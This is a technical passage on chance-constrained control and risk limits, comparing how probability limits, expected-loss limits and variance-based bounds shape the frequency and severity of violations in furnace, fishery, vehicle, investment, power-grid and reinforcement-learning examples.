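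The incentive can weaken even before the violation, because λ has little effect on the choice of action when a run will probably fail anyway. In the fishery model of Schmid and colleagues, a stock that falls below the critical level almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. When the stock is at high risk of falling that far, the optimal policy is to catch whatever is left. The older method, which penalises every unsafe step, protects the stock for most of the period and then fishes it to collapse near the end, when few steps are left to penalise. Similarly, in the steered-vehicle simulation, the vehicle kept crossing the forbidden area after entering it under a single penalty, but tended to leave as fast as possible under repeated penalties.

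How much this matters depends on whether the system can still act after a violation. Schmid and colleagues distinguish reversible violations, such as an office reaching 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, from irreversible ones, such as a plane crash. If the violation ends the run, the controller has no more actions to choose, so the loss of λ cannot make the outcome worse. The danger is greatest for systems that keep running and can go further past the limit. It is smaller for a controller that replans at every step under a fresh constraint, because each new plan restores the incentive to stay safe, provided a feasible plan exists.

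### An investor with a limit on the probability of loss

The most complete mathematical treatment of the problem comes from finance. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro study an investor who trades continuously until a fixed date to maximise the expected utility of final wealth. A value-at-risk limit requires final wealth to reach a floor with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a chance constraint whose margin is the floor minus final wealth.

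The investor can buy any pattern of final wealth across market outcomes, as long as its total price does not exceed the initial wealth. Each outcome's state price ξ is today's price of one unit of money paid in that outcome, divided by the outcome's probability. State prices are high in bad markets, when money is scarce. Without a limit, the investor chooses final wealth W = I(yξ), where I is the inverse of marginal utility and y is the number that makes the plan fit the budget. The investor therefore chooses less wealth in bad markets, where it is more expensive.

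With the limit, Basak and Shapiro prove that the optimal plan has three regions:

W = I(yξ) if ξ < ξ₁,
W = the floor if ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂,
W = I(yξ) if ξ ≥ ξ₂.

In good markets, wealth exceeds the floor without insurance. In intermediate markets, the investor buys just enough insurance to finish at the floor, and in the worst markets, the investor buys none. The state price exceeds the boundary ξ₂ with probability ε, so the uninsured outcomes are the worst ε share. The investor's preferences and initial wealth do not affect which outcomes these are.

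The reason is the same as in the furnace with surges. Lifting wealth to the floor in a given outcome costs the shortfall times the state price, and both are largest in the worst markets. The constraint counts every percentage point of probability equally, so the investor buys safety where it is cheapest. In the proof, the multiplier acts as a fixed bonus for reaching the floor in each market outcome, and the investor gets none of it for coming close.

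In one set of parameters that Basak and Shapiro use for their graphs, the investor starts with wealth 1, has logarithmic utility and a one-year horizon, and may finish below 0.90 with probability 1%. The interest rate is 5%, and the market price of risk, the expected extra return per unit of volatility, is 0.4. Under the plan the formula gives, the market is good enough in 62% of years for wealth to end above 0.90. In 37% wealth ends at exactly 0.90, and in the remaining 1% it ends at 0.40 or less, never between 0.40 and 0.90.

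Here, unlike in the furnace example, the limit makes the worst outcomes worse. Insuring the intermediate outcomes costs money, and the budget is fixed, so the investor has about 11% less than an unconstrained investor in all other outcomes, including the worst 1% of years. The chance of finishing below 0.40 rises from 0.46% to 1%. Basak and Shapiro prove a general version for investors with constant relative risk aversion when the interest rate and the market price of risk are constant. They show that the expected loss, measured from the wealth at which the worst region begins (0.40 in this example), is at least as large with the limit as without it.

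An engineer can face the same trade-off when a shared resource has to cover both moderate and extreme events. If a town builds a lower sea wall so that it can afford pumps for moderate floods, it floods less often, but the worst flood is deeper. The surge example had no shared resource, so its worst runs stayed the same.

The added harm is modest in the cases Basak and Shapiro tabulate, where losses in the worst region are 1% to 10% larger than the unconstrained investor's. In the one-year example, the average shortfall below the floor in the worst 1% of years grows from 0.51 to 0.55. The average shortfall among all violations triples, from 0.18 to 0.55, but mostly because the limit removes the mild ones. Averaged over all years, the expected shortfall falls by almost 90%. The theorem is good evidence that a probability limit can deepen the worst failures, but it gives little reason to think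 the effect is usually large.

The investor's trading before the final date resembles the widening of the spread. After a fall in the market, when wealth is close to the boundary between the floor and the uninsured region, the investor may hold a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unconstrained investor would. A recovery would lift wealth to 0.90, and a further fall would break a limit that the investor will probably break anyway. In the example, the investor holds this larger share in about 0.6% of runs at the halfway point, and in even fewer runs it is as much as about 1.7 times the unconstrained investor's. Basak and Shapiro also model a market in which some investors have such a limit, and find that their buying makes prices more volatile when the market is falling. They suggest this might help explain the large losses at banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but do not test it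 on data.

### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro's alternative is to limit the expected size of the shortfall:

E[ξ · max(floor − W, 0)] ≤ K.

Multiplying by the state price ξ turns the expected shortfall into its present value. They report that an ordinary expectation without ξ leads to the same conclusions.

The optimal plan again has three regions, but in the worst one the investor now buys partial insurance. Each extra unit of wealth in that region reduces the constrained quantity, so it helps meet the constraint even if wealth stays below the floor. Final wealth no longer jumps between regions, and in the worst region it is higher than an unconstrained investor's. The investor never holds a larger share in stocks than the unconstrained investor does.

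With the same parameters and K = 0.01, or 1% of initial wealth, the three investors compare as follows:

| | No limit | Probability limit of 1% | Expected-loss limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of finishing below 0.90 | 27.8% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Average shortfall when below 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of years | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Wealth in good markets, relative to no limit | 100% | 89% | 89% |

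The two limits cost the investor almost the same in good markets. Violations are more than three times as frequent under the expected-loss limit, so this investor would fail a 1% chance constraint, but they are less than a quarter as large on average. The expected-loss limit does not cap the worst loss, so wealth can still fall towards zero as markets get worse. Basak and Shapiro call it a first step because it controls only the average loss and not the rest of the distribution.

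### When the objective already restrains severity

The main objection to this argument is that many controllers don't minimise cost alone. Engineers often include a quadratic tracking cost, which penalises the squared distance from a target. If the target lies inside the safe range, each extra degree of violation adds a larger penalty than the last.

Suppose the furnace's objective adds 0.05 units for each squared degree of overshoot. For a 60-degree surge, the objective is now lowest when the furnace is cooled to an overshoot of 10 degrees, where the next degree of cooling would add as much to the objective as it removes in penalty. The same is true of a 20-degree surge. Letting either surge overshoot by 10 degrees lowers the objective by 5 units compared with cooling it fully, so the optimiser no longer gains more by failing in the more extreme runs. The penalty reduces the overshoot from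 60 degrees to 10, and failures are no longer concentrated in the largest surges.

The weight has to be large enough, though. With a weight of 0.005, each degree of cooling would cost more than the penalty it avoids at every overshoot up to 60 degrees, so the optimal policy would again leave a 60-degree surge uncooled. In general, if prevention costs c per degree and the penalty is q times the squared overshoot, the optimal overshoot is c/(2q) or the full uncooled surge, whichever is smaller. A quadratic cost is therefore enough if the operator can accept an overshoot of c/(2q). It also discourages a wider spread, because the expected squared distance from the target includes σ².

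The target's position matters as much as the weight. In the second vehicle simulation by Schmid and colleagues, the cost was the squared distance from a point inside the forbidden area, so minimising it drew the vehicle into that area. A furnace whose most productive temperature is above its safety limit has the same problem.

A penalty on depth can reduce the effect without removing it, as in Basak and Shapiro's model of an investor. The investor's utility is concave, and each unit of wealth becomes ever more valuable as wealth approaches zero. The probability limit still makes the worst outcomes worse, but the difference in losses between this limit and an expected-loss limit shrinks as the investor becomes more risk-averse. With a one-year horizon, a 5% probability limit and an expected-loss limit of 0.5% of initial wealth, losses in the worst 5% of outcomes are 16 times as large under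 the probability limit if relative risk aversion is 0.5. They are about 10 times as large if it is 1, and 4.5 times as large if it is 2.

*The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) considers the opposite kind of objective. Its trader shares in the profits through bonuses but can walk away from losses, so an extreme loss matters to the trader hardly more than a large one. The paper recounts an earlier result by Armstrong and Brigo that a value-at-risk limit on final wealth does not reduce such a trader's attainable expected utility at all. The trader can build a position that pays a small amount almost always and loses an enormous amount with a tiny probability. Expected shortfall (CVaR) takes the size of losses into account, but a limit on it also fails when the objective gives size so little weight, because the trader can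 make the enormous loss rare enough to satisfy the limit.

### Bounded disturbances and limited actuators

Physical bounds can also limit how severe a failure is, whatever the controller's objective. If no surge exceeds 60 degrees and the controller cannot add heat, no overshoot exceeds 60 degrees. This is enough if the furnace can withstand an overshoot of that size, but the bound has to cover the whole run. Disturbances of at most 0.5 degrees per step can add up to 50 degrees over 100 steps if the controller stops correcting them, as it may after a first violation.

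Limited actuators restrict how far a policy can push the system past the limit in the time available, but the excess can still be large. A heater that can raise a furnace's temperature by at most 2 degrees per step can take it 60 degrees over the limit in 30 steps. Weak actuators can also make failures worse, because they may be unable to bring the system back after a large disturbance. A designer who relies on physical bounds needs to calculate the largest excess that the disturbances and actuators can produce together. If that excess is acceptable, the designer can safely use the chance constraint without a separate limit on severity.

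Finance has a close equivalent in limits that apply throughout trading. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) argues that Basak and Shapiro's concerns do not apply if the risk manager recalculates value-at-risk continually, as firms commonly do. In its model, a trader under such a limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained one, and extreme losses become less likely.

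Armstrong and colleagues explain that this works because, at each moment, the risk manager calculates the risk over a short window as if the trader's position stayed fixed. Expected gain and spread both grow in proportion to the position, so at ε = 5% the limit caps the position whenever the expected gain over the window is less than 1.645 times the spread. With a one-year window, an asset avoids the cap if its Sharpe ratio (annual expected excess return divided by annual volatility) is above about 1.6. With a window of one trading day, it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 26, far above the 0.4 in Basak and Shapiro's example. A daily limit therefore acts like an actuator limit and restrains even a trader who is indifferent to extreme losses.

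Repeating the constraint may help less. Basak and Shapiro report that the optimal policy keeps its structure when the investor faces the same limit repeatedly, because the investor can still trade freely between the dates when it applies. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, however, finds that adding a limit at one intermediate date reduces extreme risk-taking, and that limits on expected losses reduce it more than value-at-risk limits do.

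The cap on positions stops working if a single permitted action can carry a rare and enormous loss. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader with access to derivatives can reach an arbitrarily high expected utility by repeatedly renewing contracts that satisfy an expected-shortfall limit at every moment. In a physical system, switching off an alarm or a cooling pump could be such an action, since it changes little in most runs. A cap on the size of each action would not prevent it, because it takes only a small movement of a switch.

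## What chance-constrained controllers do in experiments

Simulations give good evidence that an optimiser will choose to fail when the penalty for failing is small. They give much weaker evidence that its failures are more severe than they would otherwise be, mostly because the experimenters recorded whether a run failed, and perhaps the resulting penalty, but not how far it exceeded the limit.

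### A vehicle that stays at the start

In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues simulate a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle with a speed and a heading, in a square area 10 units wide. At each of 15 steps the controller picks a direction and a speed between 0 and 3. Random noise shifts the position along each axis with a standard deviation of about 0.16 units and turns the heading with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. Each run is scored by the sum of its speeds, a stand-in for battery use.

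A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches a target within the 15 steps without entering a forbidden area, which it cannot leave once inside. The required probability of success is 0.6, so ε is 40%.

For each of four layouts of obstacles, Schmid and colleagues computed two policies by dynamic programming and simulated each 1,000 times. The standard policy minimises the average cost of all runs, as in the chance-constrained problems described so far. The other policy minimises the cost of successful runs only. The average costs were as follows:

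| Layout | Standard, all runs | Standard, failed | Standard, successful | Safe runs only, all runs | Safe runs only, failed | Safe runs only, successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

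Under the standard policy, the cost of a failed run is less than a third of the cost of a single step at full speed. Most of these vehicles stay near the start until time runs out. Even this small cost may be an artefact of the computation, because the controller could choose from only 50 randomly drawn pairs of speed and heading. The slowest of 50 random speeds between 0 and 3 is about 0.06 on average, and 15 steps at that speed give a cost of 0.9. So the vehicle was probably moving as slowly as the program allowed.

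The two policies fail about equally often. The overall average is a weighted mean of the averages for failed and successful runs, so the table implies a success rate of 56% to 62% for both policies in every layout. But the average cost of a failed run is 6 to 10 times as high under the policy optimised on safe runs, because that policy's failures happen on the way to the target.

Giving up lowers the standard policy's overall cost by 1% to 21%, depending on the layout, but the policy's successful runs cost 1% to 31% more than those under the other policy. In another example, with a delivery robot, successful runs cost 21.8 on average under the standard policy and 19.7 under the other.

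An operator who accepts more failures presumably hopes for something in return, such as a shorter route past an obstacle. Schmid and colleagues tested for such a benefit in the layout with the slit, where a narrow gap through the forbidden area offers a risky shortcut and a longer route leads around it. As they lowered the required safety, the control cost of the standard policy's successful runs did not fall. The average control cost over all runs fell linearly, because more vehicles stayed at the start. A random draw between a policy that drives and one that stays put produces this linear fall, and the binary-state method makes such a draw when it mixes two policies.

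The policy optimised on safe runs did use its failure allowance to take the shortcut. With the multiplier λ at 20, it went around and succeeded in 96% of runs, with an average cost of 16.99 over the successful ones. With λ at 18, it succeeded in 64% of runs, and the average cost was 14.61. With λ at 14, most vehicles went for the slit, only 46% succeeded, and the average cost fell to 12.41.

Of the three claims distinguished earlier, these results bear on whether an optimiser gains from permitted failures. They show clearly that it can, and that it will then fail deliberately. But it gains by choosing failures that score well on its objective, and here those appear to be the mild ones. When the standard policy fails by never sending the vehicle out, the vehicle hits nothing, whereas the policy optimised on safe runs fails during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. Schmid and colleagues prefer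 the second behaviour because it matches what people expect from a controller that trades safety for performance. If the operator minds a collision much more than a late parcel, the standard policy may well be better. The published figures cannot settle this, because they do not separate collisions from late arrivals.

The failures are mild only because of how this task is set up. The constraint counts a late arrival and a collision as the same event, so the optimiser can select whichever uses less battery, which here means standing still. If the controller minimised travel time instead, or if braking used more energy than hitting something, it could select the collision. Anyone who writes a constraint that combines several kinds of failure should check which kind the controller's objective favours.

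The permitted failure probability of 40% is also far above what most safety applications would accept. A limit of a few per cent would leave less room for deliberate failure in this layout, since even the policy that took the long way around failed in 4% of runs. The optimiser might still use any allowance that remained after failures caused by noise, but the experiment did not test a limit that low.

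### Earlier reports of deliberate failure

Schmid and colleagues cite four earlier works for the observation that chance-constrained policies exploit failures that carry little penalty. Three share at least one author with the 2026 paper, so they add little independent confirmation. The fourth, Ni and Kamgarpour's *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (2024), addresses the same kind of task, reaching a target while avoiding a forbidden area, without assuming a model of the system.

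Of these simulations, the one of a steered vehicle in the 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues comes closest to a comparison of severity. Unlike the 2026 vehicle, this vehicle can enter the forbidden area and leave again, so a violation can be short or long.

Vehicles under the exact policy keep crossing the forbidden area once they have entered it, while those under the older method, which penalizes every unsafe step, leave as fast as they can. The search for λ tuned both policies to stay safe in 90% of runs, so the comparison holds the failure rate equal.

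This weakly supports the claim that severity rose, if one measures severity by duration and takes the per-step penalty as the baseline. The paper simulates 150 runs of each policy, or about 15 violations at 90% safety, and doesn't report how many steps the vehicles spent inside the area or how deep they went. The average cost of all runs was 7,260 for the exact policy and 7,580 for the older one. If the whole difference came from the 10% of runs that failed, the cost of each failed run would have been about 3,200 lower under the exact policy, but safe runs may have contributed too.

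After a violation, the exact policy is identical to the unconstrained one, so a vehicle that has entered the forbidden area behaves no worse than it would have without any constraint. However, the experiment shows that the violation lasts longer than it would have under a different penalty.

The gain is easier to see in the same paper's fishery simulation, where the exact policy caught 130.13 units at the required safety of 75%. A policy computed with the per-step penalty caught 121.69, about 6.5% less. Because a collapsed stock almost never recovers, the time of the collapse matters more than its depth. A stock that collapses at step 30 leaves 70 steps with almost nothing to catch. The extra catch is good evidence that the exact policy profits from failure, but we can't tell from it when the failures happened, and the paper gives no distribution of collapse times.

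The 2024 paper on linear programming by Schmid and colleagues shows how large the incentive to give up safety can be. In one of its tasks, a vehicle has to stay in a safe area for 15 steps and incurs a cost for its speed. The safest policy succeeds in 94.7% of runs at an average cost of 11.87. Lowering the required success rate to 90% cuts the average cost by 69%, to 3.63. The paper's remark that such policies break safety limits to exploit low-cost runs is based on the 2023 results, not on a new test.

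These figures hold for the simplified model that the program optimised, which had 121 positions and 12 actions. When Schmid and colleagues ran the same policy 10,000 times on the continuous system, it failed to stay safe in 13.65% of runs, though the constraint allowed only 10%. In the paper's two other tasks, which required the vehicle to reach a target, the success rate fell short of the requirement by 4.2 and 1.6 percentage points. So with a coarse model, even the frequency of failures, which the constraint does limit, can end up well above ε.

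### Permitted probability and violation size in a power grid

Unlike most of these studies, *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* measures how large the violations are. Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the output of power plants to meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits of the grid. Because demand and renewable generation differ from their forecasts, the paper treats each limit on a generator, a voltage or a line current as a separate chance constraint.

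The experiment solved this problem for each whole-number percentage value of ε from 1% to 15%. To estimate the expected violation of each limit, it simulated each solution with 2,000 random forecast errors and averaged the amount by which the limit was exceeded, counting zero when the limit held. The paper plots the largest of these averages within each of four groups of limits: active power, reactive power, voltage and current.

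The largest expected violation grew with ε, but not at every step. Voltage violations, however, stayed close to zero throughout because none of the voltage limits that could be exceeded was binding. The paper concludes that a smaller ε generally leads to smaller violations, but that limiting their size directly, for example with weighted chance constraints, works better.

An average that includes the zeros mixes frequency with severity, however. It equals the probability of a violation times the average excess when one occurs:

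E[max(g, 0)] = P(g > 0) · E[g | g > 0].

More frequent violations raise this average even if none of them gets any larger. For a normally distributed margin whose constraint just binds, the formula from the previous section gives both factors, in units of the standard deviation σ:

| ε | Average excess over all samples | Average excess when the limit is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.003σ | 0.34σ |
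| 5% | 0.021σ | 0.42σ |
| 10% | 0.047σ | 0.47σ |
| 15% | 0.078σ | 0.52σ |

Between ε = 1% and ε = 15%, the average over all samples grows by a factor of 23. Violations become 15 times as frequent but only about 1.5 times as severe. If the grid behaves roughly like this, most of the growth in the experiment comes from violations happening more often rather than being more severe.

In this simple model both columns rise steadily with ε, so it does not explain the dips in the experiment. According to the paper, the dips suggest that there is no one-to-one relation between the permitted probability and the size of violations. That may be right, because changing ε moves the optimal operating point, which changes each line's sensitivity to forecast errors and therefore σ. The limit with the largest expected violation can also change with ε.

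But some of the dips could be sampling noise. At ε = 1%, 2,000 samples contain about 20 violations of a binding limit, so the estimate of the expected violation has a standard error of about 30%. At ε = 15% the standard error is still 7%, while raising ε from 14% to 15% increases the true expected violation by only 9%. If the simulation drew new samples for each ε, an occasional dip would not be surprising. Using the same samples for every ε would remove most of this noise.

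The experiment compares chance constraints of different strictness but gives no violation sizes for the ordinary power-flow solution that ignores uncertainty, so it also doesn't test whether chance constraints make violations worse. It does provide evidence against the simpler worry that tightening ε might routinely increase the expected violation.

The constraint may also have little opportunity to do harm in the grid. The paper mostly fixes in advance how the generators share the work of correcting a forecast error, so the optimiser can change the planned operating point, and through it the sensitivities, but has limited influence on the spread. In the previous section, a policy that could move only the mean made violations rarer and milder.

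In one variant, the optimiser also chooses how the generators respond, which gives it more influence. On a 24-bus test system, the chance constraints raised generation costs by 7.6% with a fixed response but only 3.2% with an optimised one, probably because the optimiser can use the response to reduce fluctuations on congested lines and so needs a smaller safety margin there. If so, narrowing the spread lowered costs, unlike in the furnace example, where the operator saved wear by adjusting the valve less often and letting the spread widen. The paper doesn't report the size of violations for this variant, so this is an inference from the costs.

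The study tested the frequency of violations more thoroughly than their size. With ε set to 1% for each limit, it tested the solution on historical data from the Austrian grid operator, in which forecast errors are not normally distributed. The limit exceeded most often was exceeded in 1.4% of samples, and at least one limit was exceeded in 7.4%. The study measured the size of violations only in the simulation with normally distributed errors, which is the distribution the controller assumed. Real data would have been most informative about size, because size depends more on the shape of the tail than frequency does.

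The paper also describes how a limit on overall frequency could concentrate violations in the worst situations. Operators plan for the loss of a line or a generator, and one method sets the permitted violation probability for each outage according to how likely that outage is. For a very unlikely outage, the method may permit a very high probability of violation. If an outage is present 0.5% of the time and the overall allowance is 1%, the limits could be violated throughout every such outage and still stay within the allowance. Since a high probability of violation usually comes with large violations, the paper calls the possible consequences catastrophic. It recommends a rule of thumb that only doubles the permitted probability after an outage, unless the operator has tools that account for the impact of a violation. This is an argument about a proposed method, not a simulation result,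 but the problem has the same structure as that of the furnace that left its largest surges uncooled.

### Measurements that would settle the question

None of these experiments reports the distribution of violation sizes among the runs that break the limit. The unicycle studies give costs and success rates, and the power-flow study gives an average in which most entries are zero. A policy with only moderate violations could produce the same published figures as one with a few enormous violations.

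The missing measurements would be easy to make for the 2023 vehicle because Schmid and colleagues have published their code. A rerun would only have to record how deep each vehicle goes into the forbidden area and how many steps it spends there. The comparison should include both the unconstrained policy and the one with a penalty for every unsafe step, since either could serve as a baseline and the choice changes what the comparison tests. The 2026 vehicle is less suitable because it cannot leave the forbidden area once it has entered. It would still be useful to count its collisions and late arrivals separately. Each policy fails in about 40% of its 1,000 runs, which already gives about 400 failed runs to classify.

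For the power grid, dividing each expected violation by the frequency of violations would give the average excess in violating samples, which measures severity separately from frequency. That average can still rise merely because the constraint has removed the mild violations, as it did in the furnace with surges. The experimenter therefore also needs the share of all samples that exceed the limit by more than a fixed amount, such as 10% or 20% of a line's capacity, with and without the constraint. If that share is higher with the constraint, severe violations have become more common, regardless of any change in the mild ones.

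## Training a policy under a limit on violation probability

Most of the controllers in those experiments were derived from a known model of the system. A reinforcement-learning program starts without one, so it has to estimate from trial runs how much reward a policy earns and how often it fails. Many programs use a policy gradient method, which repeatedly runs the current policy many times and shifts it towards the actions that preceded better results than expected. Many enforce the limit on failures with a multiplier λ, which they adjust during training.

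### A budget for accumulated cost

In this field, a violation usually means that the safety costs of a run add up to more than a budget d:

C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T, with P(C > d) ≤ ε.

The margin is g = C − d, and the excess is the cost beyond the budget. The expected-cost constraint limits only the average of C.

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches a hazard, and its budget for a run is 25. Any run whose total cost exceeds 25 counts as one violation, whether the total is 26 or 500. A designer can use a graded cost, such as the number of degrees a furnace is above its limit at each step, so that the total reflects how far the furnace exceeds the limit as well as for how long. A single step at 30 degrees over then breaks a budget of 25, while ten steps at 2 degrees over do not. But all totals above 25 still count the same.

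Many papers also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that touches a hazard continuously from step 300 onwards never accumulates a discounted cost of more than 5, so it stays within the budget however long the contact lasts.

Once a run has exceeded its budget, further cost in that run does not count as another violation, just as further violations do not count after the first under a joint chance constraint. A policy can exploit this only if it can observe how much cost the run has accumulated. If it observes only the robot's position, it will behave the same way at a given position whether the total is 24 or 26.

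### The 0/1 indicator as a cost

The most direct method uses the 0/1 indicator of a violation as the safety cost. The cost is 1 at the step where the total passes the budget and 0 at every other step, and the program limits the average cost per run to ε. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) expresses the probability of reaching a bad state in the same way. Its bad states are absorbing (a run cannot leave them), so failure is close to all-or-nothing and the indicator discards little information about severity.

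With an accumulated cost, the indicator discards most of the information in a run. A near miss with a cost of 24 gives the same signal as a run with zero cost. Only the violating runs show which actions to avoid, and they are rare. At a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains about 20 of them, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 22% of its true value. At 0.1%, the batch contains about one violating run, and the standard error is as large as the rate itself.

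*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the gradient has the same problem. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative variance (the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value) is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the violation probability and N is the number of runs. A violation rate ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many runs per update for equally reliable steps. The training signal also weakens as the policy becomes safer, because there are fewer violations to learn from.

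### Limiting the quantile of the cost

A quantile carries more information than a count of violations. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the chance constraint with its value-at-risk form. If q is the level that C exceeds with probability ε, the constraint becomes q ≤ d, and the program maximises

expected reward − λ(q − d).

If the budget is 25, the program must remove 15 units of cost when the quantile is 40 but only 1 when it is 26. The multiplier λ is now the penalty per unit of the quantile instead of the penalty per violation.

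It is hard to compute how q responds to a change in the policy because a quantile, unlike an expected total cost, does not equal the immediate cost plus its expected value in the next state. Jung and colleagues prove that a similar relation holds approximately if the program gives each transition a weight, which is larger the more likely the rest of the run is to bring the total cost exactly to the quantile. They then rewrite the quantile as the expected sum of the ordinary costs and an extra cost that contains these weights. The extra cost depends on the policy, but each update changes the policy only slightly, so the program calculates the extra cost from the previous policy and holds it fixed while an ordinary policy gradient updates the policy.

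The resulting algorithm, quantile-constrained policy optimisation (QCPO), has to estimate the upper tail of the cost distribution. A neural network predicts several quantiles of the cost, and the program fits a Weibull curve to the four highest:

P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α).

The shape parameter α determines how quickly large costs become rare. QCPO therefore estimates something about severity, but its constraint uses only the quantile. If two policies have different values of α but both exceed a budget of 15 in exactly 10% of runs, each exceeds a cost of 15 · 2^(1/α) in 1% of runs. That cost is about 21 for α = 2 and 60 for α = 0.5, yet both policies just meet the constraint.

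Jung and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a driver choosing between two roads. The first road has a lower average cost but a longer tail, so a limit on average cost favours it even though its cost exceeds the critical level more often. They argue that the choice between a quantile and CVaR depends on the purpose, and suggest CVaR for an insurer setting premiums and the quantile for a car maker that has to guarantee an accident probability. The quantile suits the car maker if every accident is equally bad.

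The experiments use three simulated tasks in which a robot must reach one goal after another within 1,000 steps. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches a wrong button, a hazard or a moving obstacle, and the budget is 15. Jung and colleagues trained QCPO with ε = 10% and ε = 20% and compared it with two other methods, using 10 random seeds for each:

- A policy with a limit of 15 on its expected cost kept its average near 15 but exceeded the budget in about 35% of runs. It also had the highest return.
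- WCSAC, a method that limits CVaR and assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, met the probability limit in the simplest task but not in the other two.
- QCPO stayed close to its target in all three tasks, and in the simplest one it earned more than WCSAC at the same ε.

This is good evidence that QCPO controls how often violations happen, at least at these fairly loose limits. It even worked in the two tasks that place new goals at random, although the main theorem assumes deterministic transitions. Jung and colleagues attribute the higher return to QCPO using all the violations the limit allows. The main text gives no statistic on how far costs exceeded the budget, so the cost of a violating run may have been 16 or several hundred.

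### A bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess take a different route. Their method, Canary, limits an upper bound on the violation probability that it can estimate from all runs, including those that stay within the budget. If the cost C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ is below d, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most ε exactly when

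μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d.

At ε = 2% the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. Designers also use this inequality to tighten limits without assuming Gaussian noise, but here training can lower both μ and σ.

The stated goal of Canary is still P(C > d) ≤ ε, which ignores how far C exceeds d. But the variance depends on the squared distance of each run's cost from the mean, so a very costly run uses up far more of the allowance than a slightly costly one. Suppose that ε is 2%, the budget is 25, and every run costs 10 except for a small share that all cost the same larger amount:

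| Share of costly runs | Highest cost under the chance constraint | Highest cost under the Cantelli constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | unlimited | 25 |
| 1% | unlimited | 31 |
| 0.1% | unlimited | 77 |
| 0.01% | unlimited | 224 |

The Cantelli constraint would allow a cost of 500 in only about one run in 52,000. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies a CVaR constraint with the same ε and budget. In this example, the worst 2% of runs therefore have an average cost of at most 25.

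The way Canary assigns the variance to individual steps has the same effect during training. To estimate the variance, the program needs the average of C², which is not a sum of separate step costs. It therefore adds the running total y to the state. A step with cost c raises the squared total by

(y + c)² − y² = 2yc + c²,

and the program charges this amount at that step. For a robot that has accumulated a cost of 24, the next unit adds 49 to the squared total. At 499 it adds 999. So, unlike the indicator, which charges nothing after the budget is gone, Canary makes each further unit more expensive than the last.

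This protection also makes Canary reject some policies that are entirely safe. If half of a policy's runs have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 20, no run exceeds the budget of 25. But the mean and the standard deviation are both 10, and 10 + 7 · 10 = 80 is far above 25. Runs with unusually low costs also count against the policy because they increase the variance. If a policy has a mean cost of 10 and narrowly misses the Cantelli constraint, slightly raising the cost of a run below about 9.7 brings the policy closer to satisfying it.

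To keep training stable, Canary limits how much each update can change the policy's choice of actions. If no update within this limit satisfies the constraints, it takes the step that reduces the violation most, starting with the mean. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how much one update can violate the Cantelli constraint, but the bound leaves out estimation errors. It also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments don't discount costs, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

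### Probability and tail constraints on the same tasks

Tangri and Calliess train policies with a probability constraint and policies with a CVaR constraint on the same three tasks, so the two can be compared directly. In EcoAnt, a simulated walking robot must move forward quickly while saving battery charge, with a budget of 150. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazardous areas, with a budget of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal, and each visit to an icy tile uses 1 unit of a budget of 5.5. The permitted violation probability is 2% in all three tasks.

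The four methods besides Canary are PPO, which has no constraint; CPO, which limits the expected value of the 0/1 indicator; and CPPO and CVaR-CPO, which limit CVaR. Canary, CPO and CVaR-CPO use the same update procedure and settings, and differ mainly in how they construct the constraint. The table gives the share of runs over budget and the average reward, both averaged over the second half of training and 30 random seeds.

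| Method | EcoAnt: over budget | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: over budget | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: over budget | IcyLake: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (no constraint) | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| CPO (indicator) | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO (CVaR) | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO (CVaR) | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
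| Canary (Cantelli) | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

Canary is the only method whose average violation rate is below 2% in every task. It met the limit in all 30 seeds in EcoAnt and in 87% of seeds in both PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-CPO also met it in 87% of seeds in PointGoal, but in only 53% in IcyLake and none in EcoAnt. CPO met it in 7% of seeds in IcyLake and in none in the other two tasks. But Canary's safety comes with lower reward. In IcyLake its reward was 0.67, compared with 0.93 for CVaR-CPO, whose average violation rate was right at the limit.

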